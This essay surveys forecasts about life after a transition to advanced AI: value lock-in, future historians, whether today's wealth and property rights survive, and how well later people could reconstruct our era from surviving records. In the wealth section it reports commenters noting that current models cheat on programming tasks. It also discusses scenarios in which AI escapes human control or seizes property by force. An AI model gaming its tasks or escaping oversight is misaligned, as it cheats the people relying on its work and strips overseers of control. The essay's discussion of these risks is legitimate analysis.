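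Another possibility is drift, in which practices come and go for reasons nobody could have predicted. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?*, argues that archaeology will probably lapse. He knows of only two earlier traditions that resembled it. The Babylonians dug up ruined temples in the sixth century BC to rebuild them exactly, and Chinese scholars of the Song dynasty studied ancient bronzes to revive old rituals. Both traditions died out. Much more important practices have also vanished, such as human sacrifice, which every major civilisation of the Old World abandoned during the first millennium BC. Drift gives no answer about eating animals, but it does suggest that whatever every known society has had will probably last, and that anything unusual will need a special reason to last.

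Several of Landau-Taylor's examples fit selection better than aimless drift. Persia conquered Babylon and stopped paying for the temples, Jurchen and Mongol invasions may have ended the Song tradition, and Spain ended the Aztecs' sacrifices. Selection favours values that help their holders to multiply, win wars or win converts. If it shapes future values, concern for animals should survive where it barely hinders the people who hold it. Selection by birth rate is slow among people, but it would be fast among minds that can copy themselves in a day. The Amish have doubled in number about every twenty years by having large families and keeping most of their children in the church. Meanwhile, a preference for small families has spread through most of the world by imitation, although people who hold it have fewer children to pass it on to.

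Finally, as in Bostrom's track hypothesis, whoever builds the first superintelligence might set everyone's values. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes' *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. On this view, a forecaster who wants to know whether people will care about animals should ask what the builders think of them. AI companies publish descriptions of the values they want their models to have, but these descriptions change quickly. Anthropic published a set of principles for its models in 2023, drawn partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and replaced it with a much longer document in January 2026. The values that builders will aim for are therefore uncertain even a few years ahead, and it is also uncertain whether training will instil them.

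These processes can follow one another. Competition could select values until one party wins and makes its own permanent, or a stable government could protect free discussion long enough for people's values to converge. So a forecast about a particular value is better supported when several of these processes would produce that value.

### Ten billion historians

Scott Alexander has made an unusually specific forecast of what people will care about. He expects vast numbers of them to study those of us alive now, and concludes that a good deed will do more for someone's long-term standing than a fortune. The idea comes from his 2014 Slate Star Codex post *In The Future, Everyone Will Be Famous To Fifteen People*, which he labelled "not very serious". He returned to it in January 2026 in an Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, addressed to well-off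 people in Silicon Valley who feared they had only a few years left to get rich. He told them they would be comfortable anyway and should try to be people later historians would admire.

In 2014 Alexander estimated that about 10,000 scholars were studying ancient Greece and that ten million people had lived in its classical period, or one scholar for every thousand Greeks. If the population doubled every fifty years and the same share of people studied Greece, there would be one scholar for every Greek by about 2500, because ten doublings would multiply the number of scholars by 1,024. Some centuries later there would be about fifteen historians for each person of the early twenty-first century.

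The same kind of calculation works without a growth rate. In *On future people looking back at 21st century longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that a common estimate of 10¹⁶ future people assumes the Earth supports ten billion people per century for a million centuries. If one in a million of them studies our time, it will have ten billion historians, more than the roughly eight billion people alive today. One in a million is a reasonable share to try, since 10,000 scholars of Greece among the seven billion people of 2014 is about 1.4 in a million.

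However, those ten billion historians are spread over a hundred million years, so only 10,000 are alive in any one century, or one for every 800,000 people alive today. The claim looks much stronger if people leave the Earth. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10²³ people at once. If one in a million of them were historians, 10¹⁷ would be at work at the same time, more than twelve million for each person alive today.

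Readers of the 2014 essay found a deeper problem. Alexander had assumed that the amount of history grows steadily with time, but several of them replied that it grows with the number of people who live through it. If *N* people ever live, a share *h* of them are historians, and they spread their attention evenly over everyone, then the number of historians per person is

$$\frac{hN}{N} = h$$

A larger future doesn't give each of us more historians, because it also has more people to study. If one person in 10,000 is a historian and historians divide their attention equally among everyone who ever lives, each of us can expect a ten-thousandth of a historian, whether 10¹⁶ people live or 10³². For ten billion historians to study the eight billion of us in a future of 10¹⁶ people, our generation would need about 12,500 times its equal share of attention.

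Alexander's reason for expecting extra attention is that people will remember Earth, and the years around the singularity in particular, as a special time. That is plausible, as people do give beginnings more than an equal share. But interest in a special period can shrink as other subjects multiply. Oxford and Cambridge required Greek from every applicant until about 1920, and almost nobody thinks of restoring the rule. For the forecast to come true, all of the following must hold:

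- People, or other minds that take an interest in people, exist in enormous numbers.
- Records of ordinary lives survive (Alexander imagines colony ships carrying the whole internet of 2026 on flash drives).
- Curiosity about the past persists, and our period keeps a large share of it.
- Historians don't give nearly all their attention to a few names.

Landau-Taylor's essay partly supports the condition about curiosity, even though it suggests that traditions like archaeology are rare. By a rough count, one existed somewhere in the world for only about 600 of the last 2,600 years. But Landau-Taylor also says that all civilisations study the past and read the texts their ancestors handed down. Historians with a copy of our internet would mostly read texts, so they would need only this more common kind of curiosity.

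Concentration of attention is a more serious threat. Fame often falls off steeply with rank, so that the second most famous person gets about half as much attention as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. If *H* historians study *n* people in this pattern, the person at rank *k* gets about

$$a_k = \frac{H}{k\,(\ln n + 0.58)}$$

With ten billion historians and eight billion people, the bracket comes to about 23.4. The most famous person of our time gets some 430 million historians, and the thousand most famous get about a third of the total. Only about 5% of people get at least one historian each. At any one time, just 10,000 historians are working, so only about 430 people have one studying them. Nobody can easily tell now who those people will be, and Wait But Why's *Who From Our Modern Era Will Be Universally Known in the Year 4015?* points out that they may not be especially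 famous yet.

Machine historians could remove this limit, since a fast enough mind might read everything about all eight billion of us in an afternoon, but it is less clear that anyone should want that. Commenting on the 2014 essay, Carl Shulman suggested that later researchers might scan preserved brains for information. He added that some of the most informative experiments, such as running trillions of short-lived copies of one person in primitive conditions, could conflict with that person's wishes.

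### St Veronica and the people nobody counted

Alexander's main example in 2026 was St Veronica, who gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. She has a feast day, churches and many paintings, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is forgotten. Astral Codex Ten's readers objected that she probably never existed. The Gospels don't mention her, and one reader noted that the story of the cloth on the way to the cross appears about a thousand years later. Alexander replied that he was using her as a metaphor. Another reader concluded that people may forget what someone really did and remember a better story instead.

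Simon of Cyrene would have been a stronger example. Three Gospels name him as the man who carried the cross, although soldiers forced him to. But even a real example has the same flaw, because it starts from someone who is remembered and works backwards. It would be more useful to know what share of the people who did something kind at a historic moment are remembered for it. Tens of thousands of people were in Jerusalem, and the Gospels name about twenty who had any part in the events. If 40,000 were there, that is one in 2,000. Several of the twenty, such as Pontius Pilate and the high priest Caiaphas, already held high office.

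One in 2,000 is far better than the odds for most people of the first century, when almost nobody kept records of bystanders. Today phones and servers record a great deal about ordinary people, so Alexander's argument doesn't depend on Veronica. But his comparison between deeds and riches needs more support. He mentions Crassus, whom people remember largely for his money, and a seller of bad copper. This is Ea-nasir, who is famous because a customer's complaint on a clay tablet happened to survive from about 1750 BC. He did nothing admirable, and many honest merchants of his time left no trace.

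In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander wrote that he had got the tone of the January essay wrong and had mainly wanted to inspire people to think bigger than a job at a software company. That advice can be good even if the forecast is wrong, because most of the deeds he recommends would help people alive now.

### Broad wants and particular ones

The best-supported claims about later concerns rest on instrumental convergence. Whoever is in charge will probably want security, energy and accurate information, whatever their other goals, and competition would favour those who want these things. Claims about human societies are the next best supported, provided humans survive and still run them. Landau-Taylor expects hierarchies, private property, ideologies and something like government and money to exist in two thousand years, because every known civilisation has had them. But those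 civilisations all consisted of people, so they provide little evidence about minds that can merge.

It is safer to predict the broad categories of things people will care about than the particular objects. Landau-Taylor thinks richer societies will produce more entertainment, but not necessarily more superhero films. Similarly, people are fairly likely to take some interest in the transition itself. A society that depends on AI would have practical reasons to learn how its machines got their goals, just as engineers study the early history of a dam they have to maintain. Historians would then study a few laboratories and governments, and rely on statistics for everybody else.

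A forecast that they will *admire* particular people is much weaker, because they would have to share our standards as well as our curiosity. Carlsmith calls his own picture of grateful descendants partly a fantasy, and warns that they may care about entirely different things and will see our mistakes. Standards can change within a few generations even in one city. In 1895 Bristol put up a statue of the merchant Edward Colston to honour his gifts to its schools and charities. In 2020 a crowd threw it into the harbour because he had made part of his fortune in the slave trade.

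## Will wealth held before the transition still matter after it?

By the end of 2025, well-off people in Silicon Valley were telling one another that they had only a few years left to "escape the permanent underclass". They expected AI to take over all paid work, after which only people who already owned property would have an income and nobody else could earn enough to join them. This very confident forecast assumes that courts, share registers and prices will survive a change that may eliminate much else, and that everyone's rank will then stay the same forever.

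The Astral Codex Ten post that urged these readers to try to be remembered for good deeds instead lists Rudolf Laine's *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, on the blog No Set Gauge, among the articles that inspired the phrase. Scott Alexander summarised and answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Laine argued that once AI can do every job, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone will have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the order of rich and poor will not change, however fast the economy grows. Laine also argued that governments will have less reason to look after their citizens, because rich countries will no longer need the educated and fairly free workers who used their importance to demand votes and a share of the wealth. Laine's best case was "a more unequal, unprecedentedly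 static, and much richer Norway", with AI as the source of wealth instead of oil.

### Hammers that need no hands

The economic argument behind this fear was made by Thomas Piketty in 2013. He argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

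He was wrong about the past, they think, because capital has needed labour. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so the process corrects itself. A robot that swings its own hammer removes the correction. Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *c* a constant, then in the standard model

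$$\frac{\text{income from capital}}{\text{income from labour}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Suppose capital now earns 40% of income and capital per worker rises a hundredfold. If *σ* is 0.5, capital's share drops below 1%. If *σ* is 2, it rises to 87%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they expect advanced AI to push *σ* above 1.

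Income would then be distributed as wealth is now, and wealth is far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. For share ownership it is above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

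Trammell and Patel expect ranks to keep changing, though, and the world to end up owned by those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. Suppose wealth earns 20% a year, and one family spends 1% of its fortune annually while another spends 5%. The thrifty family would overtake the other in under 70 years even if it started with a tenth as much. So the two essays that did most to spread the idea of a permanent underclass disagree about whether anyone can move up.

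In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income will fall to nothing. He shows that this requires one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital grows without limit, which requires new machines to keep earning more than they cost however many there are. The second condition is hard to meet because AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, each additional machine must always return at least 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

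His hurdle is a little lower than it looks, because the progress that makes an old chip obsolete also lets the next dollar buy a better one. But his distinction between a falling share and a vanishing one is important. In the example with *σ* at 2, labour's share falls from 60% to 13%, but the economy grows 21-fold, so wages rise about 4.6-fold. Workers would be much richer than they are today, though much poorer than the owners of capital. This result doesn't hold if a machine can do a person's whole job, because nobody will pay that person more than the machine costs to run.

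Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital, agreed between countries so that owners can't avoid it by moving their factories. Albrecht objects that savers could respond by saving less, which would leave people with fewer machines to work with and lower their wages. That objection is good while most people still have wages, but it is much weaker when they don't, since someone with neither wages nor capital gains from almost any tax that pays them an income. Another economist, Tom Holden, suggested taxing consumption instead. Trammell later added a note accepting that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, but said it also wouldn't stop a few people from ending up with all the capital.

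### What $25,000 would buy

In Astral Codex Ten's Open Thread 415, Alexander argues that the fear is mostly misplaced even if AI does replace all labour. If the economy grows a hundredfold, roughly the growth he attributes to the Industrial Revolution, then $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings would need help, but redistributing 1% of the economy could keep them as well off as they are now, because 1% of an economy 100 times larger equals everything today's economy produces. If the economy grows a millionfold, as it might if industry spread through the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

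The sums are right, but they assume, among other things, that a saver's shares grow as fast as the economy. Much of the growth may go to companies that don't exist yet, or that only large investors can buy into. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If a saver's shares captured only a tenth of the growth, the $25,000 would become $250,000. Alexander warns against trying to pick the winners, because IBM's shareholders did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor did Yahoo's from the internet. He suggests funds that hold the whole market. Poorer households have a different problem, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is no use for building or running robots.

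The 1% also has to reach the people who need it. Alexander's figures for redistribution are American, and most of that money stays in America. Rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for underused workers to operate, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines no longer need workers. A hundredfold rise in American output could therefore leave a farm labourer in Malawi with lower wages and no claim on anyone's taxes. If output rose a millionfold, foreign aid at the usual rate would be far more than enough.

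Nobody can make more of some goods. If everyone's wealth rises a hundredfold and the number of beaches stays the same, a beach house will cost about 100 times as much, and $2.5 million will buy no more of it than $25,000 does now. Such a price rise would be much more serious for food. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income. They think this share could stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if people eventually cover the planet with solar panels and robot factories. Farms would then have to outbid power stations for the same sunlight. Unless machines could make food some other way, a large income in dollars might not buy enough to eat.

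Alexander worries most about the assumption that people can last until the growth arrives. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years, and at 10% it takes 48. He concedes that people in the first industries to lose their jobs may have "a very bad time" before then, and that there could be a lot of them, so he recommends having some savings for those years. But the same $25,000 can't both cover living expenses and stay invested to grow. Someone who spends $40,000 a year and loses their income will use it up in under eight months, or sooner if share prices fall. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise but note that share prices may fall, which hurts only those who have to sell. For anyone likely to lose their job early, $25,000 is too little, and Alexander's conclusion applies better to people with several years' expenses saved. He thinks that having tens of millions rather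 than hundreds of thousands would add little except pride.

### Who would honour the shares?

All these calculations assume that someone who owns a share before the transition still owns it afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, he compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds a problem that would arise even if the law held. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AIs, and they will end up with nearly everything. If they are not, it is hard to see how they could do business. Suppose that AIs' wealth grew by 30% a year and people's by 20%. People who began with 99% of all wealth would own about 3% a century later. They would still be immensely rich, but they would depend on the owners of the other 97% to respect their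 claims.

An essay on LessWrong made the same objection, arguing that property rests on force and that a superintelligence would have far more of it than any court, much as the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold by force. Alexander replied there that he was defending the survival of property only as one of several possibilities. He agreed that if AI escapes human control, nobody will own anything. If AI pursues the general good, it might share everything out, though he thought companies had little reason to build such a system. The remaining possibility is that AI keeps roughly following its developers' published rules, which include obeying national law. The new order would then grow out of the old one, and the people in charge would be rich under the old one and have little time to replace it.

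Other readers answered that current models already break their developers' rules, for instance by cheating on programming tasks, and that a chief executive might secretly change the rules in his own favour. Alexander thought a secret change would be hard, because the executive would have to replace the company's safety staff with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, and hide the change from everyone else for months. One reader then asked whether a whole company might change the rules to favour itself over the rest of the world.

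Wealth has survived some past transitions but not others. The Grosvenor family acquired fields west of London through a marriage in 1677, and it still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, which were built on those fields. It kept the land through the Industrial Revolution, when Britain's legal order continued without a break. In Russia, a new group seized the state, and investors who held the Tsar's bonds lost nearly everything when Lenin's government cancelled the debt in 1918. Whether property survives an intelligence explosion therefore depends on who will control the most capable AI, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

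### Permanent by choice

*AI 2040*'s epilogue assumes that property survives the transition, and gives people claims to galaxies that they can sell. Since the rich could buy those claims with what they own on Earth, today's inequality would spread through space and last. A July 2026 LessWrong essay objects to this but accepts nearly everything else in the scenario. It argues that somebody has to decide to make the claims sellable, and could decide not to.

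The essay gives two ways to do that. One is to make each person's share inalienable, so that the owner can't sell it, pledge it for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. Many legal systems already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security payments. When Russia gave its citizens freely sellable vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the economy. The other is to delay most of the allocation. Governments could at first allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years and decide about each further shell later. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, so the first allocation would cover only about 1% of the stars within 10,000 light years, and people could correct their mistakes before the next one.

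Both ideas have difficulties. Readers pointed out that someone could claim many shares by copying themselves. The essay's author would count all the copies as one person, but that gets harder as the copies become less alike. A ban on selling shares also has to last as long as the shares do, so it would need its own lock-in, with an authority that nobody can overturn. Delay requires less, since the first generation only has to avoid deciding everything.

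Alexander had listed other ways the ranking of fortunes could change. He considered it "pretty likely" that voters would tax fortunes more willingly once nobody needs to reward entrepreneurs. Rich people might divide their wealth among thousands of children. New inequalities could also develop over time. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, a person who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the next, while a neighbour who spent it all would have no savings. After some centuries, the widest gap might be between people who were alive at the start and everyone born later.

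How much a permanent wealth gap would matter depends on what money can buy. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if somebody else owned galaxies. The LessWrong essay answers that energy may buy years of life, in which case someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

### What lenders seem to expect

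Investors have money at stake on some of these questions, so their behaviour is a kind of forecast. The usual starting point is a formula for the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting inflation:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because people who may not live to spend their savings are less willing to wait. A 10% chance of dying each year adds about 10 percentage points to *ρ*.

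In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test the belief that transformative AI was near. If markets had expected it to bring either riches or extinction soon, interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years should have been high, but they were low. So either the technology was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the argument and shows that real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

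Interest rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its normal range. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. He concluded that markets were not confidently expecting growth of 30% a year within the next couple of decades, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

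The test is weaker against someone who thinks an explosion is merely quite likely. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its buyer in any future where everyone is dead or fabulously rich, so its price depends on the futures where neither happens. If the chance of an extreme outcome before then is *p*, the bond's yearly return has to rise by about

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{30}$$

That is 0.35 percentage points for a 10% chance and 2.3 points for a 50% chance. Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, so a rate of 2.75% could reflect a fairly large probability of an explosion.

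*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in interest rates instead of their level. The July 2026 version covers US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

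This is the reverse of what the formula seems to predict. With *θ* at 2, the formula would imply that a typical release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect more growth. Rich people may receive most of the gains and save them, which would push rates down. Faster growth may make government debt safer. Or the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect AI to make them poorer while it enriches people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a result from Caleb Maresca's model of this last kind, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

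If Maresca is right, low rates partly reflect fear of a permanent underclass, not a belief among investors that AI won't matter. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is correct. Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a group aren't certain an explosion is imminent, but we can't infer much from them about who would benefit from one.

### Whether to save

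The formula and the fear of an underclass lead to opposite advice. Someone who expects to become 100 times richer along with everybody else should save less now, because a dollar will matter less to them later. If *θ* = 1, a dollar's value to a person falls in proportion to their wealth. A dollar in shares then becomes $100, but each of those dollars is worth a hundredth as much to its owner, so saving it is no better than spending it today. Any chance that the owner dies or the law stops recognising the shares makes spending the better choice. For someone who expects to have no wages and no help from the state, savings are a form of insurance, because their first few dollars after the transition would be worth a great deal to them.

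Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing", so being "100 times richer" could mean different things. People would soon tire of getting more of the goods they already have, but if money could buy another century of healthy life, even rich people would have a strong reason to keep some of their money.

| If this happens | Savings made now | What a saver might do |
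|---|---|---|
| The transition is slow or never comes | Keep their ordinary value | Save for old age as usual |
| AI replaces labour, property survives, and governments share little | Decide how people live | Save as much as possible, in assets that machines need |
| AI replaces labour, property survives, and governments share a little | Matter mainly during the transition | Keep several years' expenses, with the rest in a broad stock fund |
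| Governments share widely or forbid the sale of claims | Matter little afterwards | Keep enough for the transition, and support those policies |
| AI or a small group takes everything | Are worth nothing | Spend the money, or use it to make this less likely |

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a large share of the world's wealth, rather than a comfortable life, to take unusually big risks, although they warn that such a person "will probably go bust". This advice follows from their model only if the saver cares only about rank. For most people, having enough savings to cover a few years without wages is useful in the first four rows of the table and costs little in the fifth.

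## How much could people afterwards know about events before it?

If people after the transition take an interest in our time, they will have an advantage over today's forecasters, because events leave traces only after they happen. Philosophers disagree about how large that advantage is. For our period, its size depends on which records survive and whether later people have good reason to trust them.

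### Windows and dinosaurs

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that events typically leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer them. For example, a baseball that breaks a window leaves dozens of pieces of glass, and anyone who finds a few of them near the ball can work out what happened. Reasoning from a cause to its effects is much harder. A short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out, so someone who knew only about the short circuit couldn't have predicted the fire. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. If she is right, inferring past events is generally easier than predicting future ones.

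Her best example is the death of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, scientists had many explanations, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Luis and Walter Alvarez then found that a thin layer of rock from that time contained about thirty times the usual amount of iridium, which only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put there. Other researchers found shocked quartz in the same layer. That kind of quartz occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, so most geologists accepted that an asteroid had hit before anyone found its crater in Mexico. It took longer to show that the asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, because scientists couldn't tell from the fossils then available whether the extinction had taken a few years or at least 10,000. Palaeontologists accepted this explanation after Peter Ward studied ammonites, sea creatures that left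 far more fossils than dinosaurs did.

Cleland's thesis requires only that the traces exist. She allows that some may be too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode. A superintelligence might do better with those. But some processes destroy traces altogether. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody can tell from its final position where it started.

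The philosopher Derek Turner once thought that fossilisation had destroyed the evidence of dinosaurs' colours, so rival claims about them could never be settled. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) admits that he lost this bet "in dramatic fashion". In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures that contain pigment and whose shape is related to colour in living birds. Two years later another team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

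Even that result is disputed. According to the University of Texas' *New research revises conventions for deciphering color in dinosaurs* (2014), the melanosomes of *Sinosauropteryx* don't show whether it was brown, blackish or grey, although researchers can estimate the colours of dinosaurs with more birdlike feathers. Turner argues that we can't infer from one success that most lost facts are recoverable, or from a few hopeless cases that pessimism is generally justified. Scientists have to investigate case by case how much information survives.

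His mistake is still instructive, because anyone who says that nobody will ever know something is predicting that nobody will invent a way to find out, and people are bad at predicting inventions. Such a claim is much safer when no trace survives than when one exists that nobody can read yet.

### How fast a record fades

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, describe mathematically how information about the past is lost. Suppose a system changes by chance, each state depends only on the one before, the odds of each change stay the same, and any state can eventually turn into any other. The information its present state carries about its past then falls exponentially towards zero.

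Take a court's verdict, guilty or not guilty, that scribes copy one after another. If each scribe has a 10% chance of reversing it, the chance that the *n*th copy is correct is

$$P_n = \frac{1 + 0.8^{n}}{2}$$

The first copy is right 90% of the time and the tenth only 55%, barely better than chance. However, Sober and Steel point out that branching can offset the loss. If a thousand separate lines of scribes had each made ten successive copies, starting from the original, the majority of the thousand final copies would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If all thousand scribes had instead copied the same ninth copy, the majority could do no better than that copy, which is right 57% of the time. A fact is therefore protected by the number of independent routes by which it reaches the future, and a million copies of one file may count as a single route.

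Information about the past doesn't have to fade if the final state is permanent, as in lock-in. Sober and Steel consider a population in which everyone has the same trait and no mutation can bring back the alternative. If the trait spread by chance alone, this outcome is ten times as likely if half the population once had the trait as if a twentieth did, however long ago that was. People living under locked-in values would therefore have permanent, though weak, evidence about how common those values were before. The evidence would be weaker still if the values had become universal because they helped their holders compete.

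Useless features are often the best evidence of origins. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming, so the resemblance is poor evidence that they share an ancestor. Similarly, an efficient design common to all later machines would be poor evidence of who built the first ones, since any good engineer might have arrived at it. A pointless quirk found in all the machines would be much more informative.

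### What is already missing

People are losing records of the present quickly. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, checked in October 2023 whether just under a million web pages still existed. The nonprofit Common Crawl had recorded the pages between 2013 and 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. In most cases, someone had removed the page from a website that still worked.

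Chapekis and colleagues also followed nearly five million public Twitter posts from the spring of 2023. By mid-June, 18% were no longer visible. Among posts in Turkish the figure was almost half, so a historian who relied on what remained would know less about Turkey than about most places. These figures could overstate the loss, because a post that the public can't see may still exist. In 60% of cases the whole account had become private or disappeared, and some posts came back later. The web figures could understate the loss, because they counted a page as accessible even if somebody had completely rewritten it.

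Many of the dead pages survive as copies. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from the Pew data against the Wayback Machine, its public collection of saved pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% of the total that had copies in the archive and roughly 10% that did not. Another 18% were still online but had never been saved, so they could disappear completely. Coverage was worse for older pages. The archive had copies of only about 38% of the dead pages from 2013, so nearly a quarter of all the pages sampled from that year were dead with no copy there. The most recent years look better than they should because the archive had imported data from Common Crawl, the source of the sample.

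Both studies begin with pages that a crawler had already recorded, so neither can measure the loss of pages that were never crawled. The archive's other sources are shrinking too. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports an analysis by Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab that found more than 340 local news sites now restrict the Internet Archive's access to their stories. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), major publishers began blocking it because they feared AI companies would take training data from its collection.

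Newspapers presumably keep their own copies of stories, but they sometimes edit or remove published stories without announcing it. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that archived pages are often the only reliable record of what a story originally said. A historian who suspects a newspaper of changing a story needs a copy that the newspaper doesn't control. AI companies' training data might contain many such copies, which historians could use if the companies keep the data and let them see it.

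All this weakens Scott Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that later historians with a copy of the 2026 internet could study nearly everyone alive around the singularity. The copy would lack whatever had already vanished and most of what was never public, such as private messages, phone calls and the internal documents of AI companies, which a historian of the transition might want most.

### Evidence that anyone can make

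The surviving records are also becoming harder to interpret. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. Such text may be accurate, but it is poor evidence of how people wrote or what they thought. Later historians couldn't easily filter it out with today's tools, because detectors make mistakes. The study's detector flagged substantially more pages than the final estimate, which corrects for the detector's errors, even for years before chatbots were widely available.

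Forgery weakens pictures and video more as evidence. Sober and Steel measure the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false, and they cite 8 as a conventional threshold for strong evidence. Suppose a historian finds a video of a minister taking a bribe. If the minister took one, there was perhaps a 20% chance that such a video would exist. When forgery was difficult, the chance of such a video existing for an innocent minister might have been 0.01%, which gives a ratio of 2,000. If easier forgery raises that chance to 2%, the ratio drops to 10.

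A historian who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the bribe would be 95% sure of it in the first case and 9% sure in the second. The video could be genuine and identical in both cases, and it is weaker evidence in the second only because other people can now make fakes.

Signed provenance records can restore some of a picture's value as evidence. In C2PA, the main standard, a camera or program calculates a short code from the contents of a file, adds details of how the file was made, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The check can't establish that the scene was real, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake. A picture without a record isn't necessarily fake, because most genuine pictures never had one and many websites remove them.

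The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes a test of 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, which match a file against known copies. Only 20 combinations could authenticate a file with high confidence. Some combinations are much more common than others, so this doesn't mean the methods work a third of the time. All 20 relied on a valid signed record or on a watermark that led to one. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, one of the researchers says that using signed records and watermarks together can give relatively high confidence, because the hidden watermark can lead back to a removed record.

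Signatures also become less reliable over centuries, because secret keys leak and better mathematics or computers may allow someone to work out a secret key from the public one. Whoever has the key could then sign a new "photograph from 2026", so historians would need proof that a signature was made before the key was exposed. In 1995, a company called Surety began to provide such proof by calculating a code from its customers' files and printing it in the *New York Times* every week. To backdate a file, a forger would have to replace old newspapers in libraries around the world. The printed code shows only that the file existed by that date, not that its contents are true.

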